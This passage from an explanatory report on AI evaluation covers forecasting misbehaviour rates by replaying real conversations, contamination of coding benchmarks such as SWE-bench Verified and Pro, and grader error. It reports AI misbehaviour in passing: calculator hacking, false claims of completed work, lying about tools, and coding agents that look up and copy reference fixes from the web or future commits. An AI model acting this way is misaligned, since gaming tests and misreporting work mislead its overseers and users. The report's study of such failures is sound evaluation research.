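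Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation was closer than assuming no change in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. Developers most need to know about these changes, but nobody can identify these categories before the release. The comparison also favours the simulation, because assuming no change is wrong by at least a factor of 1.5 in all of them.

Still, the forecasts were usually in the right range. Over all three releases, the median error was a factor of 1.5, so for a real rate of 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15. Forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but a forecast that copied the old rates would probably correlate well too, because some categories are hundreds of times more common than others.

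### Changes to the registered forecast

Williams and colleagues registered their predictions for GPT-5.4 in public, along with the statistical tests they would use. Registration makes it harder to adjust a forecast to fit the outcome, but the forecast changed twice:

| Version | When they produced it | p-value against no change | p-value against selected prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 March, before the release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
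| Second | 20 April, after the release but before anyone on the team had seen the outcomes | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Final | After they had seen the outcomes and corrected two errors | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The second version came from a more realistic simulation. Williams and colleagues corrected two errors. One had made the forecasts from the selected prompts worse than they should have been. The other was a copying mistake that put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. Both errors had favoured the simulation, so correcting them is to the researchers' credit. But they made the corrections after they knew the outcomes, and they say the final p-value of 0.047 is not confirmatory, although it is below the usual threshold of 0.05.

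Only the March forecast would have been available for the release decision, and it did not clearly beat either alternative. A builder who plans a similar study should test the whole pipeline on an older release before registering a forecast, so that the forecast won't need repairs.

### Environment or prompts?

A forecast can be wrong because people bring different requests to the new model, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the conditions of the real product. To separate these two causes, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. That replay uses the same requests GPT-5.4 received in the real product, so any difference from the real rate must come from the simulated environment or from chance.

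Let $r(5.4 \to 5.2)$ be the rate when GPT-5.4 replays GPT-5.2's conversations, $r(5.4 \to 5.4)$ the rate when it replays its own, and $r(5.4)$ the real rate. Then

$$\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4)} = \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)} \times \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4)}$$

The first factor on the right is the error from the prompts, and the second is the error from the environment. The two can offset each other. If one doubles the estimate and the other halves it, the forecast looks perfect although both parts are wrong.

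The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, no forecast would have been wrong by more than a factor of about 2.5. The forecast for calculator hacking was 21 times too low, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the real product. They have since fixed this, but they give no new forecast to show how much the fix helped.

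Changes in the prompts matter too. Rates of misbehaviour often varied more from week to week under the same model than from one model to the next. OpenAI sometimes changed the models' instructions during those weeks, which may explain some of the variation. Even so, Williams and colleagues now think they should have sampled only the most recent conversations. Recent conversations don't help when a new model comes with new tools, because they contain no requests that use those tools.

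### Forecasts for later models

Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's conversations with both models and compared the two simulations. Any fault in the simulation method that affects both equally cancels out, but the comparison predicts only how much the rate of a behaviour changes, not the rate itself. OpenAI also compared the GPT-5.5 simulation with GPT-5.5's real conversations, and the typical error was a factor of 1.2 for harmful content and 1.5 for other misbehaviour.

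The company highlighted four changes as unlikely to be due to chance, including a 40% rise in forbidden sexual content and a 30% fall in false claims of completed work. However, its threshold allowed a 10% risk of a false alarm in each category, and it did not adjust for the number of categories. If it still tracks about 20 categories, up to two of the four changes could be false alarms.

OpenAI also acknowledges that it couldn't fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation since making them. This loses one of the method's main advantages, which is that anyone with access to the data can later check whether a forecast was right. A builder who improves the simulation should keep a working copy of the old version until the real results are in.

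OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test in which Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each replayed the same 54,218 coding tasks from the company's employees. Graders flagged serious misbehaviour, meaning actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. Chance is unlikely to explain such a large gap. OpenAI cautions that the result doesn't directly measure safety outside the company.

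### Replaying public conversations

Outside evaluators can replay WildChat instead of ChatGPT's private traffic. Williams and colleagues tried this with 100,000 WildChat conversations and three OpenAI models. The forecasts differed from the real ChatGPT rates by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts were also right 63.9% of the time about which of two models would do better, compared with 50% for guessing.

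That accuracy is surprisingly high for conversations two to three years old, but too low for many decisions. In a companion analysis with five models, Sheahan and Carroll found that 95% of the WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. If the forecast is 10 in 100,000, the real rate could be anywhere from about 1 to 110 in 100,000.

Forecasts for the six categories closest to agents' work, such as lying about tools, had average errors about 37 times as large as those for the other categories. A few extreme misses probably explain much of this gap, since nearly all the forecasts were within a factor of 11. But WildChat is clearly a poor match for such work, since about two thirds of the sampled conversations have no more than two user messages and 3% contain only a greeting.

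Outside evaluators usually can't read the model's private reasoning, which can reveal whether a false statement was deliberate. When Williams and colleagues hid the reasoning from the grader, the average error for dishonest and similar behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. The effect varied by category, and in Sheahan and Carroll's analysis, errors for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

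Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 judging whether each reply contained anything misaligned. Their ranking almost exactly matched one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented scenarios, for the 11 models that appeared in both. This may be because both methods measure general quality more than dangerous behaviour.

The judge may also favour OpenAI's models, as Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge. Switching to another judge hardly changed the order, but that judge was an OpenAI model too. Researchers have checked forecasts based on WildChat only against OpenAI's traffic. WildChat's conversations were with OpenAI's models, so they may predict the behaviour of other companies' models less well.

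### Failures too rare to appear

A random sample will probably miss very rare failures. If a failure occurs in a share $p$ of conversations, the chance that a sample of $n$ conversations contains none is

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-np}$$

If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations and the sample is 1 million, $np$ is 0.1 and the chance that the sample contains no failures is $e^{-0.1}$, or about 90%. A developer could run the simulation, find nothing and release the model. If the product then handled 100 million conversations a day, the failure would occur about ten times daily.

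If a failure occurs at rate $p$, a sample needs about $3/p$ conversations for a 95% chance of containing at least one case, or 30 million for a rate of 1 in 10 million. A sample of 1 million with no failures shows only that the rate is probably below 3 in a million. OpenAI puts the limit for its own experiments at about 1 in 200,000 messages. Even at that rate, a sample of 200,000 would contain no cases 37% of the time.

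An audit may overlook a new kind of failure that appears only once. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would catch anything that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations. On that assumption, they could rule out new kinds of misaligned behaviour that occur more than about 3 times in 100,000. Their main evidence for the assumption is that the audit found calculator hacking, but that was fairly common in GPT-5.1. A builder could test the assumption more thoroughly by planting ten examples each of several subtle failures in the sample and counting how many the audit finds.

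Williams and colleagues suggest stratified sampling as a future remedy, in which risky conversations make up a larger share of the sample than of real traffic. Suppose that 1% of conversations are risky and contain all the failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations overall then occurs once in 100,000 risky ones, so replaying 1 million risky conversations should produce about ten failures. Multiplying the failure rate among risky conversations by 0.01 gives the overall rate. But this works only if the builder can identify the risky conversations in advance, and a new kind of failure may occur in conversations that weren't considered risky.

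Another approach, described in OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, is to have AI agents try to provoke misbehaviour in the model under test. This can prove that a failure is possible, but it doesn't show how often users would encounter it.

Rarity is much less of an obstacle in a capability evaluation. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model can do something users seldom ask for can write the request themselves instead of waiting for it to appear in a sample. They can then give it to the model as many times as the budget allows.

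## Preventing and measuring contamination

Tests built from real work are especially prone to contamination because somebody has already done the job, and the result may be in a repository, a client's files or a bounty report.

### Three ways to reach the answer

The solution may be in the model's training data even if nobody copied the benchmark. AI developers train on recent copies of public code, and a recent copy already contains the fix for an old bug. *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) studied six bug-fixing benchmarks and found over 85% of their source repositories in The Stack v2, a large public collection of code for training models. More than half of the fixes were still present in the repositories. Release notes and online discussions may also describe the fixes.

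An agent can also look the solution up during the run. Cursor, which sells its own coding agent, reports that Claude Opus 4.8 Max found the merged change or corrected file on the public web in 57% of trajectories and copied it almost word for word. In another 9%, it searched the project's stored history for the future commit that fixed the bug. *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* (2026), a summary of experiments by Zheng and colleagues, explains that the benchmark's repositories came with their full history, so an agent needed only one command to list the commits and another to display the right one. A company's internal search tools can also expose the answer, so Jha and colleagues removed requests that named the finished change.

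Finally, a team can tune a system to a test without showing it any answers, and a search for memorised answers won't detect this. If the team tries 20 prompts on SWE-bench and keeps the one with the highest score, part of the gain may apply only to those tasks. *SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) warns that teams often develop their harnesses on parts of SWE-bench.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

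OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks from SWE-bench Verified that the company considered almost impossible. In one Django task, the hidden tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly request. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1, a detail that appears in Django's release notes.

For its audit, published in February 2026, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in the benchmark.

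1. GPT-5 received the task's identifier, description, reference solution and hidden tests.
2. It had 15 turns to draw out details. It could change the instructions, the question and even the opening words of the other model's answer.
3. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new information about the task the answer contained, from "none" to "strong".
4. For each strong case, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not given too much away. People then reviewed the strong examples that OpenAI published.

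All three models reproduced some of the material. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash produced details of the description, the corrected rule for valid usernames and the exact line numbers of the change. Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and method behind an Astropy fix and quoted the developers' comment word for word. GPT-5.2 reproduced a Django fix exactly, but it had received a strong hint that the program shouldn't query the database when the username is missing. It also included the original fix's check for a missing password, though a careful programmer might have added that without seeing the original.

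OpenAI doesn't report how many of the 500 tasks each model could recall. It says models were more likely to succeed on problems they had seen, but gives no figure for the effect. The audit is therefore convincing evidence of exposure, but it doesn't measure how much exposure raised the scores.

The company also examined 138 tasks that an older model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked the faults they reported. At least 59.4% of the tasks had serious faults:

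- In 35.5%, the tests insisted on details that the description didn't specify, such as the name of a function.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description never requested. One task from SymPy, a mathematics library, describes one bug, but its tests come from a change that fixed three.
- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

OpenAI chose these tasks because o3 struggled with them, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. That share is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500. A model that solved everything except those 82 would score 83.6%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. Near that limit, a model that has memorized the original fix has an advantage, because it can supply the function name that an unfair test requires.

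After the audit, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and urged other developers to do the same. The same kind of questioning on SWE-Bench Pro found fewer and milder signs of exposure and no complete copy of a reference solution. But OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of Pro as well, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The best models had reached 80.3% on the public Pro tasks, about 30% of which were faulty, so they must have passed some of the faulty ones. This may be due to lenient tests, lucky guesses, memory or lookup.

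### How much can memorised tasks raise a score?

Suppose that a model has memorised 30% of the tasks and solves 95% of those. It solves 50% of the rest. If $m$ is the memorised share, $a$ the success rate on memorised tasks and $b$ the rate on the others, the score is

$$S = ma + (1-m)b = 0.30 \times 95\% + 0.70 \times 50\% = 63.5\%$$

If the model would also have solved half of the memorised tasks without memory, memory added 13.5 points. But if those tasks are easier and it would have solved 70% of them, its score without memory would be 56%, and memory added only 7.5 points.

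An evaluator sees only the 63.5%, not the numbers that produce it. Even if we assume that $a$ is 95%, a memorised share of 15% implies that the model solves 58% of unfamiliar tasks, while a share of 50% implies only 32%.

Removing suspicious tasks works only as well as the detector that flags them. Suppose a detector flags 80% of the memorised tasks and wrongly flags 20% of the others. After the flagged tasks are removed, the model scores about 54% on the rest, still above the 50% it would score without any memorised tasks, because the detector missed some.

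### Asking models for hidden details

A recall test, like OpenAI's, looks for information that the model couldn't have taken from the prompt. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) revealed each SWE-bench Verified issue in small pieces, from general to specific, and had experts look for details in the model's responses that the prompt had not yet disclosed. For every model, they found clear evidence of exposure on more than 65% of the tasks, and on more than 18% the model could recall part of the reference solution or the tests. The estimate of $m$ could be about 18% or well over 65%, depending on whether we count a task as memorised when the model recalls only the name of a file.

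A model's ability to name the file containing a bug is weak evidence of contamination, because anyone who knows a project well can often guess where a bug is. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a study in which models identified the right file for up to 76% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, compared with up to 53% for material from outside the benchmark. Only the gap between these figures suggests that the models were especially familiar with the benchmark, and the gap may exist because the outside material was harder.

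Comparing a model's patch with the original can also falsely suggest contamination or miss it. Wu and colleagues point out that a model may work out a similar patch from the issue alone, or remember the idea behind a fix and write it differently. *Cross-Context Verification* also cites a manual check in which about a third of successful patches belonged to issues whose text or comments already contained the solution. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a coding benchmark with rewritten requests, found little similarity between agents' solutions and the originals. This makes word-for-word copying unlikely, but *SWE Atlas* acknowledges that it doesn't rule out contamination.

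Other methods measure how predictable a text is to the model, because familiar text tends to be more predictable. These methods need word probabilities, which aren't available for many commercial models. BenchChecker, a tool by Wu and colleagues, needs only the model's written output and the project's public history.

It first tests whether the model has seen the project. It shows the model the beginning of a passage of code and checks whether the model can supply a particular missing word. The passage has to occur several times in the project, and the word has to be rare elsewhere and hard to guess from context. If a model that had never seen the project would succeed with probability $P_0$, its chance of at least $k$ successes in $n$ attempts is

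$$p = \sum_{i=k}^{n} \binom{n}{i} P_0^i (1-P_0)^{n-i}$$

With 50 attempts and a $P_0$ of 10%, we would expect five successes. Twelve or more would happen by chance only about 0.3% of the time, so that many would be good evidence that the model had seen the project.

BenchChecker then checks whether the fix was still in the project's code at the model's training cutoff, the date when its training data ends. It compares the fix with the project's code from that date and, if the result is unclear, runs the task's tests. Wu and colleagues tried the method on three open models with known training data, and it distinguished exposed tasks from clean ones well.

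The result is harder to interpret for commercial models. They all appeared to have seen every project, so the labels for individual tasks depended only on the public history and the cutoff date. These labels identify fixes that a model could have memorised, but don't show that it did.

### Is SWE-bench Verified still informative?

Wu and colleagues judge the benchmark more favourably than OpenAI does. They recalculated public leaderboard results without the flagged tasks. The top system's success rate fell from 78.8% on all 500 tasks to 74.7% on the remaining 174, a relative drop of 5.2%. For models from 2023, the relative drop was as large as 42.5%. They conclude that newer models generalise better and that the benchmark can still show real progress.

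Some of the recent drop comes from a change in difficulty. Tasks that would take a developer one to four hours make up 8% of the full benchmark but 14% of the remaining tasks. If we reweight the remaining tasks to match the original mix of difficulty, the top system scores 77.6%, 1.2 points below its published score. Wu and colleagues also report relative drops of at least 20% on the one-to-four-hour tasks, but they measured these drops on 25 tasks or fewer.

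However, the model may still have seen the fix for a task that passes their check. A task passes if the fix had disappeared from the project's code by the cutoff date, but the model may have read it in an older copy of the code, in the pull request or in SWE-bench itself. If so, the drop understates the effect of memory.

Epoch AI once described the benchmark's error rate as relatively low but now labels the benchmark "Flawed". Scores have risen far too much since 2023 for memorization to explain the whole gain. But OpenAI was right to stop using the benchmark for leading models, because differences of a few points near the top could easily come from exposure to the problems during training and from faulty tests.

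### Comparing old tasks with new ones

If a model does better on tasks from before its training cutoff than on similar tasks from after it, memorization is a likely reason. *Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?* (2025) notes that several earlier works considered contamination's impact limited, and cites the original SWE-bench finding that difficulty doesn't depend on an issue's date. That finding is little use for judging current models, because they finished training after all the benchmark's fixes were public.

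Two projects collect newer issues automatically: SWE-rebench, from Badertdinov and colleagues at Nebius, and SWE-bench-Live, from a team at Microsoft. Models did much worse on both than on SWE-bench Verified. The March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3 solved 39.7% of SWE-bench Verified and 21.3% of SWE-rebench tasks from March and April 2025. In *SWE-bench Goes Live!*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the same harness and settings on SWE-bench Verified, where it solved 43.2% of tasks, and on SWE-bench-Live, where it solved 19.25% of 1,319 tasks.

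These gaps are weaker evidence of contamination than they seem, because people had screened the tasks in SWE-bench Verified for clarity and fairness, while the newer sets relied on automated checks. Claude's success rate on SWE-bench-Live showed no clear trend across issues from early 2024 to early 2025. Claude solved 23.0% of the tasks from projects that also appear in SWE-bench and 18.9% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. In SWE-rebench, GPT-4.1's score fell from 31.1% on tasks from January 2025 to 26.7% on those from March and April, but no other model declined noticeably. To measure the effect of memory properly, a builder would have to apply the same screening to old and new tasks.

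A project's popularity is a poor substitute for task dates when checking for contamination. *The Recall Trap* (2026) used popularity to check whether memorization explained an effect in SWE-bench Verified and found almost no relationship between popularity and the effect. But every project in the benchmark is popular, so models may have seen them all. *The Recall Trap* describes testing on tasks from after the training cutoff as the decisive check.

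### Altering a familiar task

Chen and colleagues changed the appearance of SWE-bench Verified tasks without changing what the software does. They reworded the issue, renamed files and functions, reordered the code within files and rewrote the code near the bug. Django's `QuerySet`, for example, might become `LedgerSuite`. Their software translated the agent's finished work back so that the original tests could grade it.

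With all the changes in place, GPT-5.4-mini's success rate fell from 46.8% to 35.6%, GPT-5.1's from 44.6% to 36.2%, and DeepSeek-v4-Flash's from 72.8% to 66.8%. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's fell by 14.4 points, but it attempted only the 300 tasks with the strongest evidence of exposure. The new names caused most of the decline, while rewording the issue lowered success rates by at most two points.

Misleading names could make any project harder to understand, even for an agent that had never seen it. To check this, Chen and colleagues applied the same changes to 110 tasks created after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The model solved 17.27% of them (19 tasks) both with and without the changes. This suggests that the changes don't make tasks harder in themselves, but the check is weak. A proportional drop as large as the one on SWE-bench Verified would have been only four or five tasks, and chance could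 hide a drop that small.

The method measures a model's familiarity with a project as well as its memory of a particular answer. In one Django task, the agent needed 37 actions with the original names and 217 with the new ones, but reached the same fix. That familiarity helps people who work with Django, so a builder who treats all the performance lost under the new names as false would underestimate how useful the model will be to them.

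### What each defence costs

| Defence | What it limits | Comparison over time | Outside checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continually refreshed tasks | Training exposure, until models train on the new fixes | Difficult, because the tasks change | Easy if the tasks are public |
| Private code | Training exposure and web lookup | Easy while the set stays the same | Outsiders see only the method and scores |
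| Held-out tasks | Tuning | Easy while the tasks stay secret | Possible only after release |
| Blocked lookup | Lookup during the run | Scores from before the block aren't comparable | Easy if the builder publishes the setup |
| Rolling replacement | Training exposure and tuning | Reliable only on tasks that editions share | Possible for tasks the builder has retired and released |

Automation makes it practical to refresh test sets. Badertdinov and colleagues narrowed about 450,000 pull requests to 21,336 tasks and selected 294 of them for their benchmark. They run every model themselves, five times in the same harness, and mark results that include issues that predate the model. Zhang, He and colleagues planned to add tasks every month.

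Refreshing the set lowers its quality. Badertdinov and colleagues trained a model to predict whether a task's tests were fair, and it was right 67% of the time, compared with 56% for always giving the more common answer. Refreshing the set also doesn't prevent lookup, because developers have to publish a fix before it can become a task.

Feng and colleagues avoid published answers by writing their own tests for public requests and running them on later versions of the project. If a later version already does everything the task asks, they drop the task. This protects only against solutions in the part of the project's history they search, and somebody has to write a new reference solution for each task.

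Private code gives stronger protection, but only if the developers of the tested models agree not to keep the tasks or train on them. For public benchmarks, OpenAI recommends password protection and *canary strings*, unique pieces of text that let AI developers find the benchmark and remove it from training data. These protect the benchmark's files but not the original fix, which remains in the project's repository.

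A held-out set can reveal that a system has been tuned to the public tasks if the system improves on those tasks but not on comparable secret ones. The builder should limit how often each team can submit, because a team can use repeated scores to tune its system to the secret tasks without seeing them.

Agents can find a task's solution in the repository's later commits as well as on the internet, so tests need to block both. Superconductor, a software company whose test agents had searched GitHub for the reference solution, now restricts direct web access and cleans each repository before a run. It deletes the later commits and every pointer to them but keeps the earlier history, so agents can still use version control as a developer would.

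Even then, the installed software may contain the answer. Cursor describes a task about a 2019 bug in jq, a data-processing program, where the test machine had a version of jq that already included the fix. Builders should install software from before the fix and search the trajectories for attempts to look up the solution. An offline library, as in a sealed security test, can replace some of what the agent can no longer look up, but it should also date from before the fix.

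Another option is to remove the tasks that each model seems to have memorized. According to *SWE Atlas*, Anthropic did this for Claude Opus 4.7's headline results on three SWE-bench variants. If developers remove different tasks, though, their scores no longer come from the same test, so they should also publish their scores on the full test and the list of excluded tasks.

With rolling replacement, as in Meta's Harvest, the builder retires some tasks in each edition and adds new ones. To compare scores across editions, the builder can run an older model on the new edition. Suppose the older model scored 50% on last year's edition and scores 40% on this year's, while a new model scores 52% on this year's. The published scores rose by two points, but on the same tasks the new model is 12 points ahead. This works only while the older model remains available, so the builder should also keep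 a small secret set of tasks that appears in every edition.

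## Grading open-ended work and estimating grader error

Hiding the answer from the model is little use if the grader rejects good work or accepts bad work. Both errors are common with real jobs, because the people who wrote the original requests weren't thinking about how to grade the results.

### Why real work is hard to grade

*Research Update* (2025), from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, compares automatic tests with human review. One of its tasks is based on a function that a developer of stdlib, a large JavaScript library, wrote to cut a piece out of a text without splitting an emoji in half. The function's 26 tests check what it returns for inputs such as Hindi words and emoji with different skin tones. They can't check whether someone else's version has proper documentation or follows the library's style, which the maintainers also care about.

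Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that developers write the tests in a pull request to check one particular change, not to define what every good solution must do.

The request is often incomplete too, and filling the gaps makes it less like ordinary work. *Senior SWE-Bench*, a coding benchmark from the data company Snorkel AI, uses SWE-Bench Pro's Open Library task as its example of an over-specified request. The task's instructions are 6,008 characters long and contain about 39 names from the code.

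An agent may reach a correct result by unacceptable means. Scale Labs, the research group at Scale AI, tested 16 medical agents on 750 real patient cases. Up to one in five correct verdicts relied on an investigation that the case writers had explicitly prohibited. A grader that reads only the verdict would miss this, so where the method matters, the grader also needs the trajectory.

### Choosing a grader

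| Grader | Best suited to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Executable tests | Software and data, where a program can observe success | They may reject valid alternatives and miss poor quality |
| Rubric | Reports and analyses that need particular facts | Work can meet every criterion and still be poor |
| Expert comparison | Designs, documents and other work that people judge as a whole | It is slow, and experts disagree |
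| Model judge | Large numbers of outputs | It may favour certain styles or models |

A builder can choose among them in this order:

1. Write down what a pass should mean. "The program no longer crashes" and "a maintainer would merge this" need different graders.
2. Write executable tests for every part of that claim that a program can observe.
3. Try to turn the rest into true-or-false criteria. Have two experts apply them separately to the same ten outputs, and rewrite any criterion on which they disagree.
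4. If the experts agree about which work is better but can't express it as criteria, have them compare each output with the reference outcome without knowing who made which.
5. Use a model judge only to repeat a procedure that experts have already carried out, so that there are human verdicts to check it against.

Many jobs need more than one grader. Snorkel AI separately tests whether the software works and scores the quality of the code. An AI agent follows recipes from experts to write tests that fit each submitted solution, so a solution needn't use the same names as the original. But the tests may differ between submissions, and the builder also has to check the agent's work.

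### Checking the grader before trusting it

Before running any model, the builder should give the grader some work whose correct verdict is already known:

1. *An empty submission* should fail. If it passes, the task was already complete or the tests are unreliable.
2. *The reference solution* should pass every time, including on other machines.
3. *Valid alternatives* should pass. The builder can ask two or three practitioners to do the job without seeing the grader or the reference. Attempts that the grader rejected but an expert considers correct are another source.
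4. *Deliberate cheats* should fail. Examples are a repair that handles only the case in the request, a report that offers two conflicting answers, and a message that claims success when the agent did nothing.
5. *Ordinary attempts* should get the same verdict from the grader as from independent experts. The experts need to see a random sample of both passes and failures without knowing the grader's decisions.

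Snowflake's *Benchmarking Coding Agents at Scale* describes a company test that uses several of these steps. Each of its 65 tasks had to pass with the real fix and fail without it, then get through 11 automatic checks and an adversarial review.

Running the reference solution once isn't enough. In *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied three benchmarks in which agents try to make software faster. They ran 740 reference solutions three times on each of four types of cloud machine. The solutions met their benchmark's rules in every run for 411 of 498 tasks in SWE-fficiency, 39 of 102 in GSO and 11 of 140 in SWE-Perf. The median SWE-Perf solution cut the running time by 0.03%, far less than the normal variation between runs.

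The rule for combining results into a score also needs checking. In SWE-fficiency, a submission's ten worst tasks made up 58.5% to 82.8% of the weight in its score. When Chen and colleagues limited the penalty for slow results, six of eight submissions changed rank.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro

Before SWE-Bench Pro was released, Deng and colleagues had people verify that its tests were relevant and gave consistent results. Neither check would catch a relevant, consistent test that rejects a valid alternative solution.

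In July 2026, OpenAI published an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automatic filter read the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then reviewed the flagged tasks in two ways. In one, AI agents that had access to the code and could run tests investigated each task several times, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark). In the other, five experienced software engineers examined each task, and this review found 249 (34.1%). Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken.

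Most of the faults were of four kinds:

- The tests insist on details of the implementation that the request doesn't mention.
- The request leaves out something the tests require, and a solver couldn't reasonably infer it.
- The tests check too little, so an incomplete solution can pass.
- The request points the model towards the wrong behaviour.

Weak tests were the fault the engineers chose most often, for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agent review. The two reviews overlapped on the kind of fault in 74% of cases.

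The 30% could be too low, because the 445 unflagged tasks never got the deeper review. It could also be too high, because the engineers may have expected to find faults. "Not broken" wasn't their most common label for any flagged task, which could reflect either that expectation or a very accurate filter. OpenAI doesn't report giving them any unflagged tasks for comparison. A builder who runs such an audit should mix some in without telling the reviewers which they are.

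Models can also pass some "broken" tasks. The agent review found faults that could make good work fail in about 23% of tasks. A model that failed all of those tasks could score at most about 77%, but the best score was 80.3%.

Estimates of grader error depend on which results reviewers check. Epoch AI once estimated that 5–10% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified were flawed, but OpenAI's audit of the tasks that o3 often failed raised the figure to at least 16%. Tasks that strong models keep failing are a good place to start, but reviewers also have to read the answers that passed, because failures reveal little about graders that are too lenient.

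Scale AI does not appear to have responded publicly to the SWE-Bench Pro audit. Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that OpenAI did not publish its verdicts on individual tasks. Without them, the benchmark's makers can't contest particular cases, and nobody else can recalculate scores on the sound tasks. Ganhotra wants every leaderboard to publish its audit results and a second score on any cleaner subset, and would apply the same standard to companies' internal benchmarks.

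OpenAI now hopes for tests that experienced developers write specifically for models. Another remedy is to keep a real request and write new tests for it, since many of the faults come from reusing old tests.

### How grader errors change a score

Let $p$ be the share of tasks on which the agent's work is truly good. Let $a$ be the share of good work that the grader accepts, and $b$ the share of bad work that it accepts. Then

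$$\text{observed score} = p \times a + (1-p) \times b$$

Suppose that an agent does good work on 90% of tasks, and that the grader accepts 70% of good work and 5% of bad work. The score is

$$0.9 \times 0.7 + 0.1 \times 0.05 = 63.5\%$$

Here is how the same grader would score weaker and stronger agents:

| True success rate | Observed score | Share of recorded failures that were good work |
|---|---|---|
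| 50% | 37.5% | 24% |
| 70% | 50.5% | 42% |
| 90% | 63.5% | 74% |
| 100% | 70.0% | 100% |

A flawed grader can still detect large improvements. Scores on SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and grader error alone is unlikely to explain such a rise. But progress is hard to see near the top of the scale. An agent whose true success rate improves from 90% to 95% has halved its failures, yet its score in this example rises by only 3.25 points. Most of its recorded failures are also good work that the grader wrongly rejected, so they are a poor guide to what the agent can't do.

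If the builder knows $a$ and $b$, the formula can be reversed:

$$p = \frac{\text{observed score} - b}{a - b}$$

But the result is very sensitive to errors in $a$. With an observed score of 63.5%, an estimate of 65% for $a$ implies a true success rate of 97.5%, while an estimate of 75% implies 83.6%. Repairing the grader is therefore better than correcting its scores afterwards.

When repair isn't possible, experts can review random samples of the recorded passes and failures. If they find that 99% of the passes and 74% of the failures are good work, the true success rate is about 0.635 × 99% + 0.365 × 74%, or 90%. The samples must come from the agent being tested, because $a$ and $b$ can differ between agents.

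Differences in how often a grader accepts each agent's good work can reverse a ranking. For example, if a grader accepts 5% of bad work from both agents, an agent that does good work 95% of the time and has 70% of it accepted scores 66.75%. A weaker agent that does good work 85% of the time could score 68.75% if it happened to follow the grader's hidden preferences more often and had 80% of its good work accepted.

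Lenient graders are more of a problem when an agent gets credit for a task if any of several attempts passes. Snowflake's best agent solved 62 of 65 tasks at least once in three attempts. This is a reasonable measure of what an agent can do, but it gives bad work three chances to pass. If a grader accepts 5% of bad work and its mistakes are independent, an agent that can't do a task will still get credit for it 14% of the time.

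### Would maintainers accept the patches?

METR has done two studies of the gap between passing tests and producing usable work. The August 2025 study used 15 issues from the stdlib project and three from Hypothesis. These had taken the maintainers an average of 1.3 hours each. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in a basic harness, passed the original developers' tests in 38% of its attempts, give or take 19 percentage points.

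METR staff then reviewed 15 patches by hand, and none was ready to merge. Four had passed the tests. All four did not include adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar faults, and one did not implement the main functionality correctly. The reviewers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make each of the four usable, about a third of the time the original work took.

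Four patches are weak evidence about how often a passing patch is mergeable. If half of all passing patches were mergeable, a sample of four would still contain no mergeable ones 6% of the time. The reviewers were also not the projects' maintainers, and many projects have lower standards for documentation and tests than these two.

The second study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), is larger and uses real maintainers. Four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The patches came from five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years earlier. Nobody told the maintainers who or what had written each patch.

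The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, although the projects had once accepted all of them. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 68%, so a raw rate of 34% becomes 50%. It counted patches that failed the automatic tests as rejected. After the adjustment, the maintainers' scores averaged 24.2 points below the test scores, with a standard error of 2.7 points, compared with a gap of 34.9 points before it. Even with the adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

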